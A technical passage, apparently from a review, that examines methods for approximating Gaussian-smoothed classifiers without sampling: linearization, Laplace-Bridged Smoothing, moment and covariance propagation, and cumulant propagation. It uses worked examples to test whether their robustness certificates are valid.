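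In the October experiments, Campbell and colleagues added noise to half of the training images. This directly trains v to give the same answer on noisy copies, which is what CERTIFY counts, so the noise alone could explain much of the rise from 0.079 to 0.423. They report no run with the noise but without the gradient penalty. They had also changed the distance term and the length of training since June, so the improvement in the L-bound between the two ImageNet runs has several possible causes.

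The CIFAR-10 experiment is easier to interpret, because its published training procedure adds no noise. There, v had higher certified accuracy than both sampled classifiers under the modified CERTIFY. This suggests that the penalty can make a network steadier under noise, at least at σ = 0.1. The result doesn't show that v's probabilities match the average of f.

### Measuring the error directly

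Neither paper compares v(x) with a sampled average of f around the same x, though this test would take little compute. Estimating the average to within 0.01 requires about 38,000 noisy copies of each image. At the speed Campbell and colleagues recorded, that would take about 1.4 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, or four hours for 10,000 test images. For 1,000 ImageNet images, it would take about 28 hours.

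The test should average the quantity that v was trained to match, which is softmax probabilities in the October loss, and report the largest errors as well as the mean. It should also include the original f, because if f(x) is already as close to the average as v(x) is, the training has not improved the approximation. Testing a network retrained with noise but no penalty would separate the effect of the noise from that of the penalty. Repeating the comparison at several noise levels would show whether v matches more or less smoothing than intended, which is a real possibility given the factor-of-two discrepancy in the published loss.

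The last part of the test would use attacked images. Starting from each test image, a search could follow the gradient of the difference between v and a sampled average of f to look for their largest disagreement. A large disagreement would rule out any ε smaller than it. Finding none would be encouraging but would not prove a uniform bound.

Campbell and colleagues released their code and trained models, so other researchers could run these tests. It appears that no one has published an independent replication, and that the team has not published a later response about what their certificates cover. As of February 2026, the computer science bibliography dblp listed both papers only as preprints. Finlay, a co-author, includes neither under 2020 or 2021 in his own *Publications* list, though he does not present the list as complete.

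## Is it enough to treat the network as linear around the input?

Some methods approximate the Gaussian average of an existing network from its output and derivatives at x, without training a second network. They work when the network is close to linear over the whole region the noise reaches. For ordinary image classifiers that region is very large, and a linear approximation may greatly overstate how often the network gives noisy copies of x the same label.

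### A Taylor expansion of the average

For a smooth function f with a single output, averaging the Taylor series over the noise gives

Gaussian average = f(x) + (σ²/2) Δf(x) + (σ⁴/8) Δ(Δf)(x) + higher terms,

where Δ is the Laplacian from the heat equation. If f is linear, its average is simply f(x). Otherwise the Laplacian gives the first correction.

On CIFAR-10, the Laplacian is a sum of 3,072 second derivatives, one for each coordinate of the image. Hutchinson's estimator avoids computing them one by one. It draws a vector ε whose coordinates are randomly +1 or −1 and computes the second derivative along it, εᵀHε, where H is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. Over many draws, the terms that multiply different coordinates average toward zero, leaving the sum of the diagonal, which is the Laplacian. Gaussian vectors would also work, but *Error-Corrected Inference-Time Scaling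 for Imperfect Diffusion Models* (2026) prefers ±1 because Gaussian vectors add error from the diagonal terms. According to *Efficiently Access Diffusion Fisher* (2025), keeping the error below 10% with 90% probability takes at least 351 evaluations. If positive and negative curvatures nearly cancel, no fixed number of draws guarantees a small relative error.

The Laplacian can also be computed exactly. *Collapsing Taylor Mode Automatic Differentiation* (2025) describes a method that carries the output, its d first derivatives and a running Laplacian through the network together, a total of d + 2 vectors. For an ImageNet image that is about 150,000 vectors, more than the 100,000 noisy copies that CERTIFY normally uses.

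Even the exact Laplacian is of little use for ReLU networks. When a unit applies a function a to its input z, the Laplacian of the result is

Δa(z) = a′(z) Δz + a″(z) ‖∇z‖².

The second-derivative calculation starts from zero, since the image is a linear function of itself. A ReLU's second derivative is zero except at its kink, so every layer passes on zero, and the network's Hessian is zero almost everywhere. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *SmoothHess* when they tried to measure how pairs of input features interact. Averaging the Hessian over noisy copies still gives zero, even though the Gaussian average of the network is curved. In the earlier example of a single ReLU with input 0.5, every term after the first is zero, so the expansion gives 0.5. The true average is 0.698, and the difference comes entirely from noise that crosses the kink.

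The expansion works even less well for votes. Unless x lies exactly on a decision boundary, the vote for its class is 1 everywhere nearby, so all its derivatives are zero. The expansion then gives a top-class probability of 1 and an infinite certified radius for almost every image. Softmax probabilities do have a nonzero Laplacian, but it reflects only the curvature of the softmax on the linear piece containing x, so it also misses the kinks between linear pieces.

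Torop and colleagues recover the missing curvature with an extension of Stein's lemma, a standard identity for Gaussian averages. They multiply the network's gradient at each noisy copy of the input by the noise, divide by σ² and average. This suits their goal of explaining predictions, but it requires sampling again, and anyone willing to run the network on many noisy copies could average its outputs directly.

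Replacing each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth function of similar shape, avoids sampling but produces a different kind of smoothing. Torop and colleagues trained a small network to have interaction strengths of 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants around the origin. At the origin, Gaussian smoothing gave about 2.5, the mean of the four, at all but the smallest noise levels, while SoftPlus gave 2.5 only within a narrow range of settings.

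### How far the noise reaches

In high dimensions, the length of a noise vector is nearly always close to σ√d, because its square is the sum of d squared components that each average σ². At σ = 0.25, this length is 13.9 for CIFAR-10 and 97 for ImageNet. The largest radius CERTIFY can certify at this σ with 100,000 noisy copies is 0.95, so the noise moves an image about 15 times that far on CIFAR-10 and about 100 times that far on ImageNet.

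This distance would not matter if the network were exactly linear. A linear function responds only to the part of the noise along its gradient, and the noise in any one direction has a typical size of just σ. The effects of curvature, however, add up over all directions. Suppose an output has the same second derivative κ in each of the 3,072 directions. Moving the image by 0.5 in one direction changes the output by 0.125κ more than a linear model predicts. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25, the average difference from the linear prediction is 96κ, which is 768 times as much. A network can therefore look linear within the certified radius and still be far from linear under noise.

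### Class probabilities from a linearized network

*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) linearizes the logits and then calculates how often the class would change. It defines average-case robustness as the probability that a network gives the noisy image the same class as the clean one. When this probability is above one half, it equals p_A.

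For each rival class i, let gᵢ be the top logit minus the rival's logit. In the linear model, noise adds a zero-mean normal variable with standard deviation σ‖∇gᵢ‖ to this margin, so the noiseless margin is gᵢ/(σ‖∇gᵢ‖) standard deviations above zero. The top class stays the same if all the margins stay positive. The correlation between two margins is the cosine of the angle between their gradients. If there are two margins, each two standard deviations above zero without noise, the top class stays the same 95.5% of the time when the gradients are perpendicular and 97.7% when they point the same way. In general, the probability that it stays the same is a multivariate normal probability with one dimension per rival. This has no closed form, but a computer can estimate it without running the network again.

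Han and colleagues tested two ways of choosing the linear model. The Taylor estimator uses the margins and gradients at x. The minimum mean squared error (MMSE) estimator averages them over a few noisy copies of x, which approximates the linear function that best fits the network across the noise. They compared both estimators with a vote over 10,000 noisy copies on an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network. Both were accurate at small σ and got worse as σ grew, with MMSE slightly more accurate. The network's softmax probability was the least accurate estimate. Networks trained with a gradient penalty stayed close to linear over a wider range, so the estimates remained accurate at larger σ, but the strongest penalty lowered test accuracy from 94% to 85%.

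For 50 images at σ = 0.1, the vote took 35 seconds, MMSE took 2 seconds and Taylor took less than 1 second. The noisy copies were run in batches on a graphics card. The MMSE timing used five noisy copies per image, while the accuracy comparison used 500.

The paper's theoretical error bound covers only quadratic decision boundaries, and it does not hold as printed. It multiplies together one curvature term for each rival, so a single rival with a flat boundary would make the bound zero, however curved the others were. With only one rival this problem disappears, but the bound is still missing a factor of √d. Once that is restored, the Taylor estimator's error is at most about

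0.4 σd λ/‖∇g‖,

where λ is half the largest second derivative of the margin in any direction. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, guaranteeing an error below 0.01 would require λ/‖∇g‖ to be less than about 0.00003.

Han and colleagues offer their estimators for debugging, which does not require a guarantee. The estimates can identify images near a decision boundary, and Han and colleagues used them to show that one CIFAR-10 network was much less stable on airplanes than on frogs. The estimates are less suitable for certifying robustness. With two classes, the noise level cancels out of the radius, as it does for a linear classifier, leaving g/‖∇g‖. For a nonlinear network, this is only a first-order estimate of the distance from x to the boundary, and a curved boundary may be closer.

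### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, build a complete certification procedure on a linearized network. They want to certify existing networks that nobody trained on noisy images, and to do so on small devices. Their method, LBS, works as follows:

1. Run the network once on the clean image to get its features, the outputs of the second-to-last layer. Compute the Jacobian J of the features with respect to the image.
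2. Assume that noise η changes the features by Jη.
3. Treat the weights of the last layer as uncertain too, with a Gaussian distribution around their trained values. The curvature of the training loss sets its width. This is called a Laplace approximation.
4. Calculate the mean and covariance of the logits, and assume that the logits are jointly Gaussian. The covariance combines the effects of the input noise and the uncertain weights.
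5. Convert this Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of K class probabilities. It has one positive parameter aₖ for each class.
6. Draw 100,000 lists from the Dirichlet distribution and count how often the class with the largest parameter has the highest probability.
7. Compute a Clopper-Pearson lower bound from this count. If it is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

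The draws in step 6 replace CERTIFY's noisy copies and are very cheap, because each one is only a list of K random numbers.

The conversion in step 5, called the Laplace bridge, is older. Hobbhahn, Kristiadi and Hennig (2020), in *Fast Predictive Uncertainty for Classification with Bayesian Deep Networks*, adapted it to calculate how uncertainty about a network's weights affects its class probabilities. If logit k has mean μₖ and variance sₖ², the parameter is

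aₖ = (1/sₖ²) [1 − 2/K + (e^μₖ / K²) Σₗ e^(−μₗ)].

The formula ignores correlations between logits.

The next table gives certified accuracy at σ = 0.5. The CIFAR-10 network is a 110-layer ResNet, and the ImageNet network for LBS is a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Times are for one image on an A100 graphics card.

| | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, sampling, trained on clean images | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 9.8 |
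| CIFAR-10, sampling, trained on noisy images | 63.4% | 41.4% | 21.8% | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10, LBS, trained on clean images | 85.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% | 0.7 |
| ImageNet, sampling, trained on clean images | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 123.5 |
| ImageNet, sampling, trained on noisy images | 56.5% | 45.4% | 34.6% | 123.5 |
| ImageNet, LBS, trained on clean images | 67.0% | 58.2% | 46.5% | 10.8 |

On CIFAR-10, LBS scored highest at every radius among the methods that Lin and colleagues compared. On ImageNet, UCAN, a sampling method with asymmetric noise, scored slightly higher than LBS at radii 0.5 and 1.0.

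The speedup on the A100 is 14-fold for CIFAR-10 and 11-fold for ImageNet. It is larger on small devices, which cannot run many noisy copies in parallel:

| Device and network | Sampling | LBS | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano, ResNet-110 | 91.8 s | 2.8 s | 33× |
| Jetson Orin Nano, SqueezeNet | 33.3 s | 1.2 s | 28× |
| Raspberry Pi 4, SqueezeNet | 690.9 s | 1.4 s | 494× |
| Raspberry Pi 4, ShuffleNet | 240.2 s | 0.9 s | 267× |

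LBS still takes much longer than a single forward pass. In the 0.7 seconds it takes, the sampling code could have run the network on about 7,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image. Lin and colleagues count only the operations in the Dirichlet step, not those needed to compute the Jacobian.

### What the confidence bound covers

The Clopper-Pearson bound in LBS accounts for one source of error, the randomness of the draws from the Dirichlet distribution. More draws bring the count closer to the Dirichlet distribution's own value. They do not bring it closer to the network's true p_A, which can differ for several reasons:

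- The features may not respond linearly to noise.
- The uncertain weights belong to a different classifier from g, whose weights are fixed.
- The logits may not be Gaussian.
- The Dirichlet distribution may not match the Gaussian one.

LBS subtracts no margin for these errors, so its radius is not a proven one for g.

Lin and colleagues' main theorem concerns only the last item. It bounds the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the Dirichlet distribution and the softmax of the Gaussian logits by a constant times the size of the logit covariance, plus smaller terms. The theorem is asymptotic, assumes that this covariance is small, and doesn't give a value for the constant. Pinsker's inequality converts such a divergence into a bound on the difference in probabilities, and ensuring an error below 0.01 this way requires a divergence below 0.0002.

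The proof also uses a different Dirichlet distribution from the algorithm. Its parameters match the mean and covariance of the class probabilities to first order, whereas the algorithm sets them with the Laplace bridge formula. In general, no Dirichlet distribution can match both the mean and the covariance. With ten classes it has ten parameters, and matching the means uses nine degrees of freedom, which leaves one to fit 45 independent entries of the covariance.

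The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the covariance is small. Lin and colleagues justify this by saying that small covariances are typical of the cases that matter for certification, but their own sampling results suggest otherwise. At σ = 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained on clean images rarely assigns the right class to a majority of an image's noisy copies, so its logits must change a great deal. Either the linear model predicts a small covariance and is wrong, or it predicts a large one and the theorem does not apply.

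Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that the bridge has "no analytic error estimate". They tested it on three Gaussian distributions with three classes each, and the Dirichlet distribution was as close to the true distribution as a histogram of between 750 and 10,000 samples. This is good evidence that the bridge suits their own uses, such as recognizing unfamiliar images. But a certificate depends on how often another class outscores the top class, and the bridge can get that frequency badly wrong.

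For example, suppose a two-class network has equal and opposite logits, with a gap of 5 on the clean image, and noise makes the gap exactly normal with standard deviation s. The bridge then gives parameters (1 + e⁵)/s² and (1 + e⁻⁵)/s².

| s | True p_A | p_A from the Dirichlet | True radius | Radius from the Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.841 | 0.9998 | 1.00σ | 3.54σ |
| 10 | 0.691 | 0.996 | 0.50σ | 2.69σ |
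| Growing without limit | 0.5 | 0.993 | 0 | 2.47σ |

The linear model and the Gaussian assumption are both exact here, so all the error comes from the bridge. The formula matches the distribution's peak and the curvature there, but the number of lost votes depends on the tail.

The limiting value of 0.993 is the softmax probability on the clean image. With any number of classes, the class with the largest parameter has the largest component in at least a fraction aₖ/Σₗaₗ of the Dirichlet draws. If all the logits have the same variance, the variance cancels from this ratio, which then depends only on the clean logits. A network that is very confident on the clean image then gets a high p_A from LBS however strong the noise is. Real logits have unequal variances, so this lower limit is not exact in practice. Lin and colleagues do not report testing for the effect.

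### Larger radii than sampling

An exact calculation can validly certify a larger radius than sampling because it removes the cap that a finite sample puts on the radius, as happened with decision-stump ensembles. This can't explain a larger radius from LBS, which applies a Clopper-Pearson bound to 100,000 draws and so has almost the same cap as CERTIFY.

CERTIFY, which uses sampling, certified 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at radius 0 on a network trained on clean images, while LBS certified 85.4% on a network trained the same way. Sampling's caution explains little of this gap. A certificate at radius 0 requires only that one class have more than half of the probability, and with 100,000 noisy copies CERTIFY misses few such images apart from near-ties. If the two networks behave alike, then for about 77% of the test images LBS reports a majority of noisy votes that does not exist, and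 its certificates for those images are false for the smoothed classifier g.

The radius formula also does not justify treating an LBS certificate as a claim about the classifier that LBS itself defines, which returns the class with the largest Dirichlet parameter. The formula applies to the Gaussian average of one fixed function, but LBS computes a new linear model for every image. Nothing in the method limits how fast the resulting probabilities change from one image to the next.

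Attacks on similar networks make the claim doubtful in practice. Campbell and colleagues found that perturbations of length 0.491 or less fooled their undefended CIFAR-10 network on half of the images. LBS certified 81.1% of images at radius 0.5 on a network that was also undefended. If the two networks were about equally fragile, at least 31% of the test images would be certified at radius 0.5 and also have an adversarial example within that radius. LBS usually returns the network's ordinary label, so most of these examples would probably fool it too. Lin and colleagues report no attacks on their certified images, although one successful attack within a certified radius would disprove the certificate for that image.

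Training on noisy images provides another check, because it makes a network's answers steadier under noise. This training raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0 from 8.4% to 63.4% with sampling, but modestly lowered certified accuracy with LBS. Lin and colleagues suggest that noise training brings the classes closer together and spreads out the logits, which makes the bridge less accurate and its certificates more conservative. A simpler possible explanation, based on the two-class example, is that networks trained on noise tend to be less confident on clean images, and LBS may be measuring that confidence more than stability under noise.

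## Can the noise be carried through the layers by formula?

Moment propagation accounts for the ReLUs that the noise switches on or off, which linearizing the network at x ignores. It starts from the mean and covariance of the noisy input and calculates the mean and covariance of each layer's activations (the outputs of its units) in turn, ending with the logits. The calculation is exact for the first hidden layer but relies on an assumption about the shape of the distribution after that. Even exact moments would not be enough for a certificate, because two networks can have logits with the same means and covariances and still return a given class at very different rates.

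### The first hidden layer

An affine layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b. If the input has mean μ and covariance Σ, the output has mean Wμ + b and covariance WΣWᵀ, whatever the shape of the distribution. In randomized smoothing the input is Gaussian with mean x and covariance σ²I, so the value each unit in the first hidden layer receives is exactly Gaussian, like the score of a linear classifier.

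Suppose that this value has mean μ and standard deviation s. The mean output of a ReLU is then

m = μΦ(μ/s) + sφ(μ/s),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The mean of the squared output is (μ² + s²)Φ(μ/s) + μsφ(μ/s), and subtracting m² gives the variance.

For example, a unit might have four inputs, each with a weight of 2 or −2, and a value of 0.5 before noise. At σ = 0.25, the noise gives that value a standard deviation of 0.25 × √16 = 1. With Φ(0.5) = 0.691 and φ(0.5) = 0.352, the mean output is 0.5 × 0.691 + 0.352 = 0.698, the value that the Taylor expansion missed. The output's standard deviation is 0.744, which is below 1 because the ReLU replaces all negative values with zero.

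The next layer adds up many such outputs, so its variance also depends on their covariances. Suppose one hidden unit receives a standard normal value y and another receives −y. Their outputs add up to |y|, which has a variance of 0.363. Adding the two variances without the covariance would give 0.682, almost twice as much.

Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, derive a formula for this covariance. If two Gaussian values have correlation ρ, the covariance of the two outputs is

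Σₖ (ρᵏ/k!) · (s₁ᵏ dᵏm₁/dμ₁ᵏ) · (s₂ᵏ dᵏm₂/dμ₂ᵏ), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

For a ReLU, the first derivative of m is Φ(μ/s), the probability that the unit is on. The first term is therefore the covariance of the two inputs multiplied by both units' probabilities of being on, and the later terms correct it. In the example with y and −y, the exact covariance is −0.159; one term gives −0.250, two give −0.170 and four give −0.164. This is a hard case for the series because the terms shrink slowly when the correlation is −1.

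Wright and colleagues checked the formula on pairs of ReLUs with a correlation of 0.5. The largest error was 0.020 with one term and 0.0004 with four, compared with 0.116 for another group's 2019 approximation. The formula also works for other activation functions if their mean output has derivatives.

### Where exactness ends

The ReLU in the worked example outputs exactly zero 31% of the time, so its output is not Gaussian. The next affine layer still transforms the mean and covariance exactly. But the formula for m requires a Gaussian input, and the weighted sums in the second hidden layer are only approximately Gaussian. The usual algorithm treats them as Gaussian anyway and repeats the same steps at every layer.

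For example, a second-layer unit might receive the input |y| − 1, which has mean −0.202 and standard deviation 0.603. From these values, the ReLU formula gives a mean output of 0.153, but the true mean is 0.167. The input mean and standard deviation are correct, so the 8% error comes entirely from the shape of the input distribution.

The central limit theorem gives some support for the Gaussian approximation. A sum of many terms is close to Gaussian if no small group of them dominates and they are not too strongly dependent. Wide layers with random weights meet these conditions well, but training can create strong dependence. Wright and colleagues list a theory of when the approximation applies as an open question.

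Errors at one layer also change the moments passed to the next. *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* (2024) raises this problem for methods that match moments layer by layer, and proposes linearizing each nonlinear layer instead. For the unit in the worked example, linearizing would give a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so it is less accurate at the first ReLU, where moment matching is exact.

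### Closed forms with a single ReLU layer

A network with one ReLU layer between two affine layers avoids the Gaussian assumption, because its ReLUs receive exactly Gaussian values. In 2018, Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem published closed forms for the mean and variance of its outputs. The mean formula covered any Gaussian input, but the variance formula required an input centered at zero and a first layer without biases. Smoothing centers the noise at an image, so it needs a more general variance formula. *Network Moments* (Alfadly, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) gave one as an infinite series. With twenty terms, the largest error in the paper's tests was about 0.003 for the average product of two ReLU outputs.

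To handle deeper networks, Alfadly and colleagues keep one ReLU layer and replace everything before it with one linear approximation and everything after it with another. The next table shows the average relative difference, over all test images and classes, between the resulting moments and estimates based on 10,000 noisy copies. The network is LeNet, a small convolutional network, and the images are from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

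| Noise level (pixels from 0 to 1) | Error in mean logit | Error in logit variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.3% | 10.0% |
| 0.01 | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 0.05 | 10.9% | 7.0% |
| 0.1 | 20.5% | 15.3% |

The errors are already large at a noise level of 0.1, and most certification experiments use σ = 0.25 or more. Each image also needs its own linear approximations. When Alfadly and colleagues computed them for only 250 representative images and used those of the nearest representative for each input, the error in the mean at a noise level of 0.05 rose from 11% to 52%. They used the formulas to design Gaussian noise that shifts the network's expected logits towards a wrong class, a task that depends on means rather than vote shares.

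### Covariance propagation in deep networks

Wright and colleagues keep every ReLU and carry the full covariance matrix through all the layers. They tested this on random networks with four and eight layers and on a LeNet-style network trained on MNIST, in which they replaced the pooling layers because the formula doesn't cover them. On the trained network, they ran 75,000 copies of each of 200 test images, adding noise with a random covariance. For all ten logits, the sampled mean was on average within 0.1% of the calculated one. The sampled variance was 0.1 to 0.9% larger than the variance they calculated, and 38 to 73% larger than the variance calculated with the 2018 method of Bibi and co-authors.

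These are good results on a trained network, although a small one. If all the errors were this small, they would hardly affect a certificate, because a 1% error in the variance of a Gaussian margin changes the radius by half a percent.

The amount of computation is a bigger problem. A forward pass through a layer with n inputs and n outputs takes about n² multiplications, while updating the covariance takes on the order of n³. One covariance pass therefore takes as much computation as running the network on n noisy copies, up to a constant factor. For layers of 1,000 units, that is less than CERTIFY's 100,000 copies require, but far more than one forward pass.

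Convolutional networks have many more activations than that. The first layer of ResNet-50 produces about 800,000 of them from an ImageNet image. Their covariance matrix has about 640 billion entries, which would take up 2.6 terabytes at 32-bit precision. Some earlier methods track only the variances, which takes little more memory than a forward pass. But the example with y and −y shows how wrong this can be.

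### From moments to a class probability

Suppose a two-class network's margin, the top logit minus the other one, has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 under the noise. If the margin is Gaussian, it is positive with probability Φ(2) = 0.977, and the certified radius is 2.0σ. But a margin that equals 2.5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 has the same mean and standard deviation. The top class then wins outright only 80% of the time, and a slight shift in the distribution turns the ties into losses, so the certified radius is 0.84σ.

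No distribution with these moments does worse. This follows from Cantelli's inequality: a variable with mean m > 0 and standard deviation s is positive with probability at least

m² / (m² + s²).

To prove it, let D be the mean m minus the variable, and let u be any number ≥ 0. Whenever the variable is zero or negative, D is at least m, so (D + u)² is at least (m + u)². The average of (D + u)² is s² + u², so the probability of a nonpositive value is at most (s² + u²)/(m + u)². This bound is smallest at u = s²/m, where it equals s²/(m² + s²).

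| Mean margin, in standard deviations | Radius if Gaussian | Radius for any distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ | 0 |
| 2 | 2.00σ | 0.84σ |
| 3 | 3.00σ | 1.28σ |
| 5 | 5.00σ | 1.77σ |
| 10 | 10.00σ | 2.33σ |

With more than two classes, the top class must beat every rival. Cantelli's inequality bounds the chance of losing to each rival, and the sum of these bounds limits the total chance of losing. If each of the nine margins in a ten-class network has a mean five times its standard deviation, the total is at most 9/26, so p_A is at least 0.654 and the certified radius is at least 0.40σ. If each mean is only twice the standard deviation, the nine bounds add up to more than 1, so this method gives no certificate.

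The Gaussian assumption can produce a false certificate even when the moments are exact. Suppose the two units from before have weights scaled so that moving the image by σ along one direction changes y by 1. Let y be 0 at the clean image x, and let f return class A when 3 − |y| is positive. f is an affine-ReLU-affine network, so its moments have exact formulas. It returns A within a slab extending 3σ to either side of x.

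The margin has mean 2.20 and standard deviation 0.603, so the Gaussian assumption gives p_A = 0.99987 and a radius of 3.65σ. The true p_A is 0.9973, which certifies 2.78σ. The smoothed classifier g changes its prediction just short of 3σ, so the Gaussian radius is too large. Cantelli's inequality certifies 1.48σ, which is correct but only about half the radius from the exact probability.

For networks with a single ReLU layer, exact moments and Cantelli's inequality give a valid certificate for g without any noisy copies. A system can compute this certificate for each incoming image and abstain unless the bound on p_A exceeds one half, so an attacker within the certified radius could at most make it abstain. For deeper networks, the inequality requires moments that nobody has calculated exactly, and a small error in them would leave the bound unproven.

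The variance of the softmax scores under the noise can tighten the certificate by excluding some of the worst cases that the ordinary certificate must allow for. Schuchardt and colleagues smooth the softmax scores and consider every function whose score has at least the observed mean and at most the observed variance. The lowest average that any of these functions could have at the attacked input is a valid lower bound for the actual network. However, this method needs the mean and variance of the softmax score, which the moments of the logits do not determine.

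### Symbolic Gaussian Smoothing

Mata, Arjomandbigdeli and Bak (2025) apply moment propagation directly to certification in *Symbolic Gaussian Smoothing*. They describe the method as a deterministic variant of randomized smoothing that computes the exact mean and covariance of the output distribution in a single pass, and they claim it gives "exact, non-probabilistic guarantees". On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), they report accuracy comparable to sampling and certified radii 10% larger on average.

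The moments can be exact in a network with one ReLU layer. With a second ReLU layer, a method that passes only means and covariances from layer to layer cannot be exact in general. The unit with input |y| − 1 is a counterexample.

The guarantee also needs a valid way to get from the moments to p_A. Cantelli's inequality is valid, but it usually gives a much smaller radius than the true p_A does, so it would be surprising if it gave a larger average radius than sampling. A Gaussian assumption could easily give a larger radius, as it did in the slab example, but that radius was 31% too large.

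Removing the allowance for sampling error could also account for a 10% increase. At 99% agreement, this alone raises the radius by about 2% over CERTIFY with 100,000 copies and by about 18% over CERTIFY with 1,000. We therefore can't tell from the average increase whether the new radii are correct.

To help settle this, one could run the classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and compute an upper confidence limit on p_A. A calculated p_A above that limit would almost certainly be too high. In the slab example, the limit would be about 0.998, so the test would easily reject the false value of 0.99987. Passing the test on every image would be good evidence, though not proof, that the method works on similar images.

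### Cumulants

Means and covariances don't fully describe a distribution's shape. Wu and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center add information about the shape with quantities called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the covariances. The third-order cumulant of a single variable is its average cubed deviation from the mean, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. For a Gaussian distribution, all cumulants above the second order are zero, so these higher cumulants describe how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

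Cumulants suit wide networks because the cumulants of independent variables add when the variables are summed. If n independent terms are each scaled by 1/√n to keep the variance of their sum fixed, the sum's third cumulant shrinks like 1/√n and its fourth like 1/n. In a wide random layer, each additional order therefore matters less than the one before, and the approximation can stop after a few orders.

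Matrix multiplications are straightforward, since each cumulant of the output is a weighted sum of input cumulants of the same order. For the activation functions, Wu and colleagues use expansions in Hermite polynomials (1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on). The product of any two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero under a standard normal distribution, so cutting off the expansion after a few terms leaves the best polynomial approximation of its degree, in mean squared error under the Gaussian. The coefficient of order k is the kth derivative of the mean output m with respect to μ. These derivatives also appear in the covariance formula of Wright and colleagues, which is a special case of the formula in this method.

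When the input to an activation function has a third cumulant κ₃, the mean output becomes approximately

m + (κ₃/6) d³m/dμ³.

For the unit with input |y| − 1, κ₃ is 0.218 and the third derivative is 0.348, so the correction is 0.013. This raises the estimate from 0.153 to 0.165, close to the true 0.167. The correction is less accurate in the slab example, which estimates a small probability. The Gaussian assumption gives a 0.00013 chance of losing class A. Including the third cumulant raises this to 0.0012, but the true value is 0.0027. The radius falls from 3.65σ to about 3.05σ, which is still slightly too large.

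The basic algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a maximum order K.
2. Start with the cumulants of the input noise, N(0, I). The covariance matrix is I and everything else is zero.
3. At each matrix multiplication, transform the cumulants of every order up to K.
4. At each activation function, use the Hermite coefficients to calculate the new cumulants from the old ones, dropping the small terms.
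5. At the output, return the first-order cumulants, which are the estimated means.

Step 4 needs extra care with cumulants that involve the same unit more than once. The covariance between two different units in a random network is typically of order 1/√n, so its higher powers are negligible in wide networks. The covariance of a unit with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink with width. Wu and colleagues therefore expand both the activation function and its powers, and when K is odd they also track one number that summarizes the cumulants of the next order. Without these two changes, making the network wider did not reduce the error.

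Storing and multiplying large tables takes most of the memory and time. With K = 3 and n = 256 units per layer, the third-order table has about 17 million entries. The basic algorithm's running time grows like n^(K+1). The factorized version stores the highest-order table as a combination of smaller ones. For K of 3 or more, this cuts the running time by a factor of about n without changing the answer, though the time now grows with the square of the number of layers.

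### What the theorem and the tests cover

For a network of width n, sampling reaches a mean squared error of ε² with about 1/ε² forward passes, each taking n² operations, for a total of n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their basic algorithm matches this total and that the factorized one needs only about n/ε², a factor of n fewer, provided that ε² is at most of order 1/n².

The theorem applies to fully connected networks with a fixed number of layers, in the limit of large width. The weights are independent normal random variables, and the error is averaged over them. The activation functions must be polynomials, though Wu and colleagues believe the proof can be extended to others.

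The experiments used ReLU networks up to 256 units wide, with random weights, and about 17 billion samples per network to estimate the true means. At width 256, for the same number of arithmetic operations, the factorized algorithms had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight hidden layers, they were less accurate than sampling once K reached 4. The basic algorithm's error grew roughly like the Kth power of the number of layers, while sampling's error doesn't grow with depth. Comparing by running time was less favorable to the new algorithms, partly because the program carried out some steps inefficiently, but they were still more accurate than sampling with two hidden layers.

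The results on rare events matter most for large certified radii. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3, and estimated the probability of a 1 with K = 3. The calculation took about as many operations as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is worse than always guessing zero once the probability is below 1 in 5,695. The cumulant estimate was typically within 30% even for probabilities 100 times smaller than this threshold.

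If the rare event were a noisy copy getting another class, its probability of about 1.8 in a million would correspond to a radius of 4.64σ, and a 30% error in that probability would change the radius by only 0.05σ. With 5,695 noisy copies, CERTIFY can certify a radius of at most 3.03σ. Extrapolating from the mean and variance under a Gaussian assumption was less accurate, mainly because it left out the third and higher cumulants. The same error produced the false certificate in the slab example.

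Wu and colleagues studied rare events because ordinary training may never sample a very unlikely but catastrophic output. As a first step towards training with calculated losses, they trained a network with layers of 8 units to imitate a random network with layers of 16. It learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with sampled losses. They suggest this may be because the estimates have good guarantees only for random networks, and the trained network stops being random as it learns.

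### From random networks to smoothed classifiers

Some of the differences between this work and randomized smoothing are easy to handle. The theorem assumes noise centered at zero with standard deviation 1, while smoothing needs it centered at x with standard deviation σ. But W(x + ση) equals Wx + σWη, so it is enough to treat Wx as a bias and multiply the first layer's weights by σ. The algorithm accepts biases, and Wu and colleagues used them in their tests with another activation function, tanh.

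The output also has to change, because an average logit does not give a certified radius. For two classes, a threshold on the margin can serve as the last activation function, as in the rare-event test. For ten classes, one could estimate the probability that each other class outscores the predicted class, then add these probabilities.

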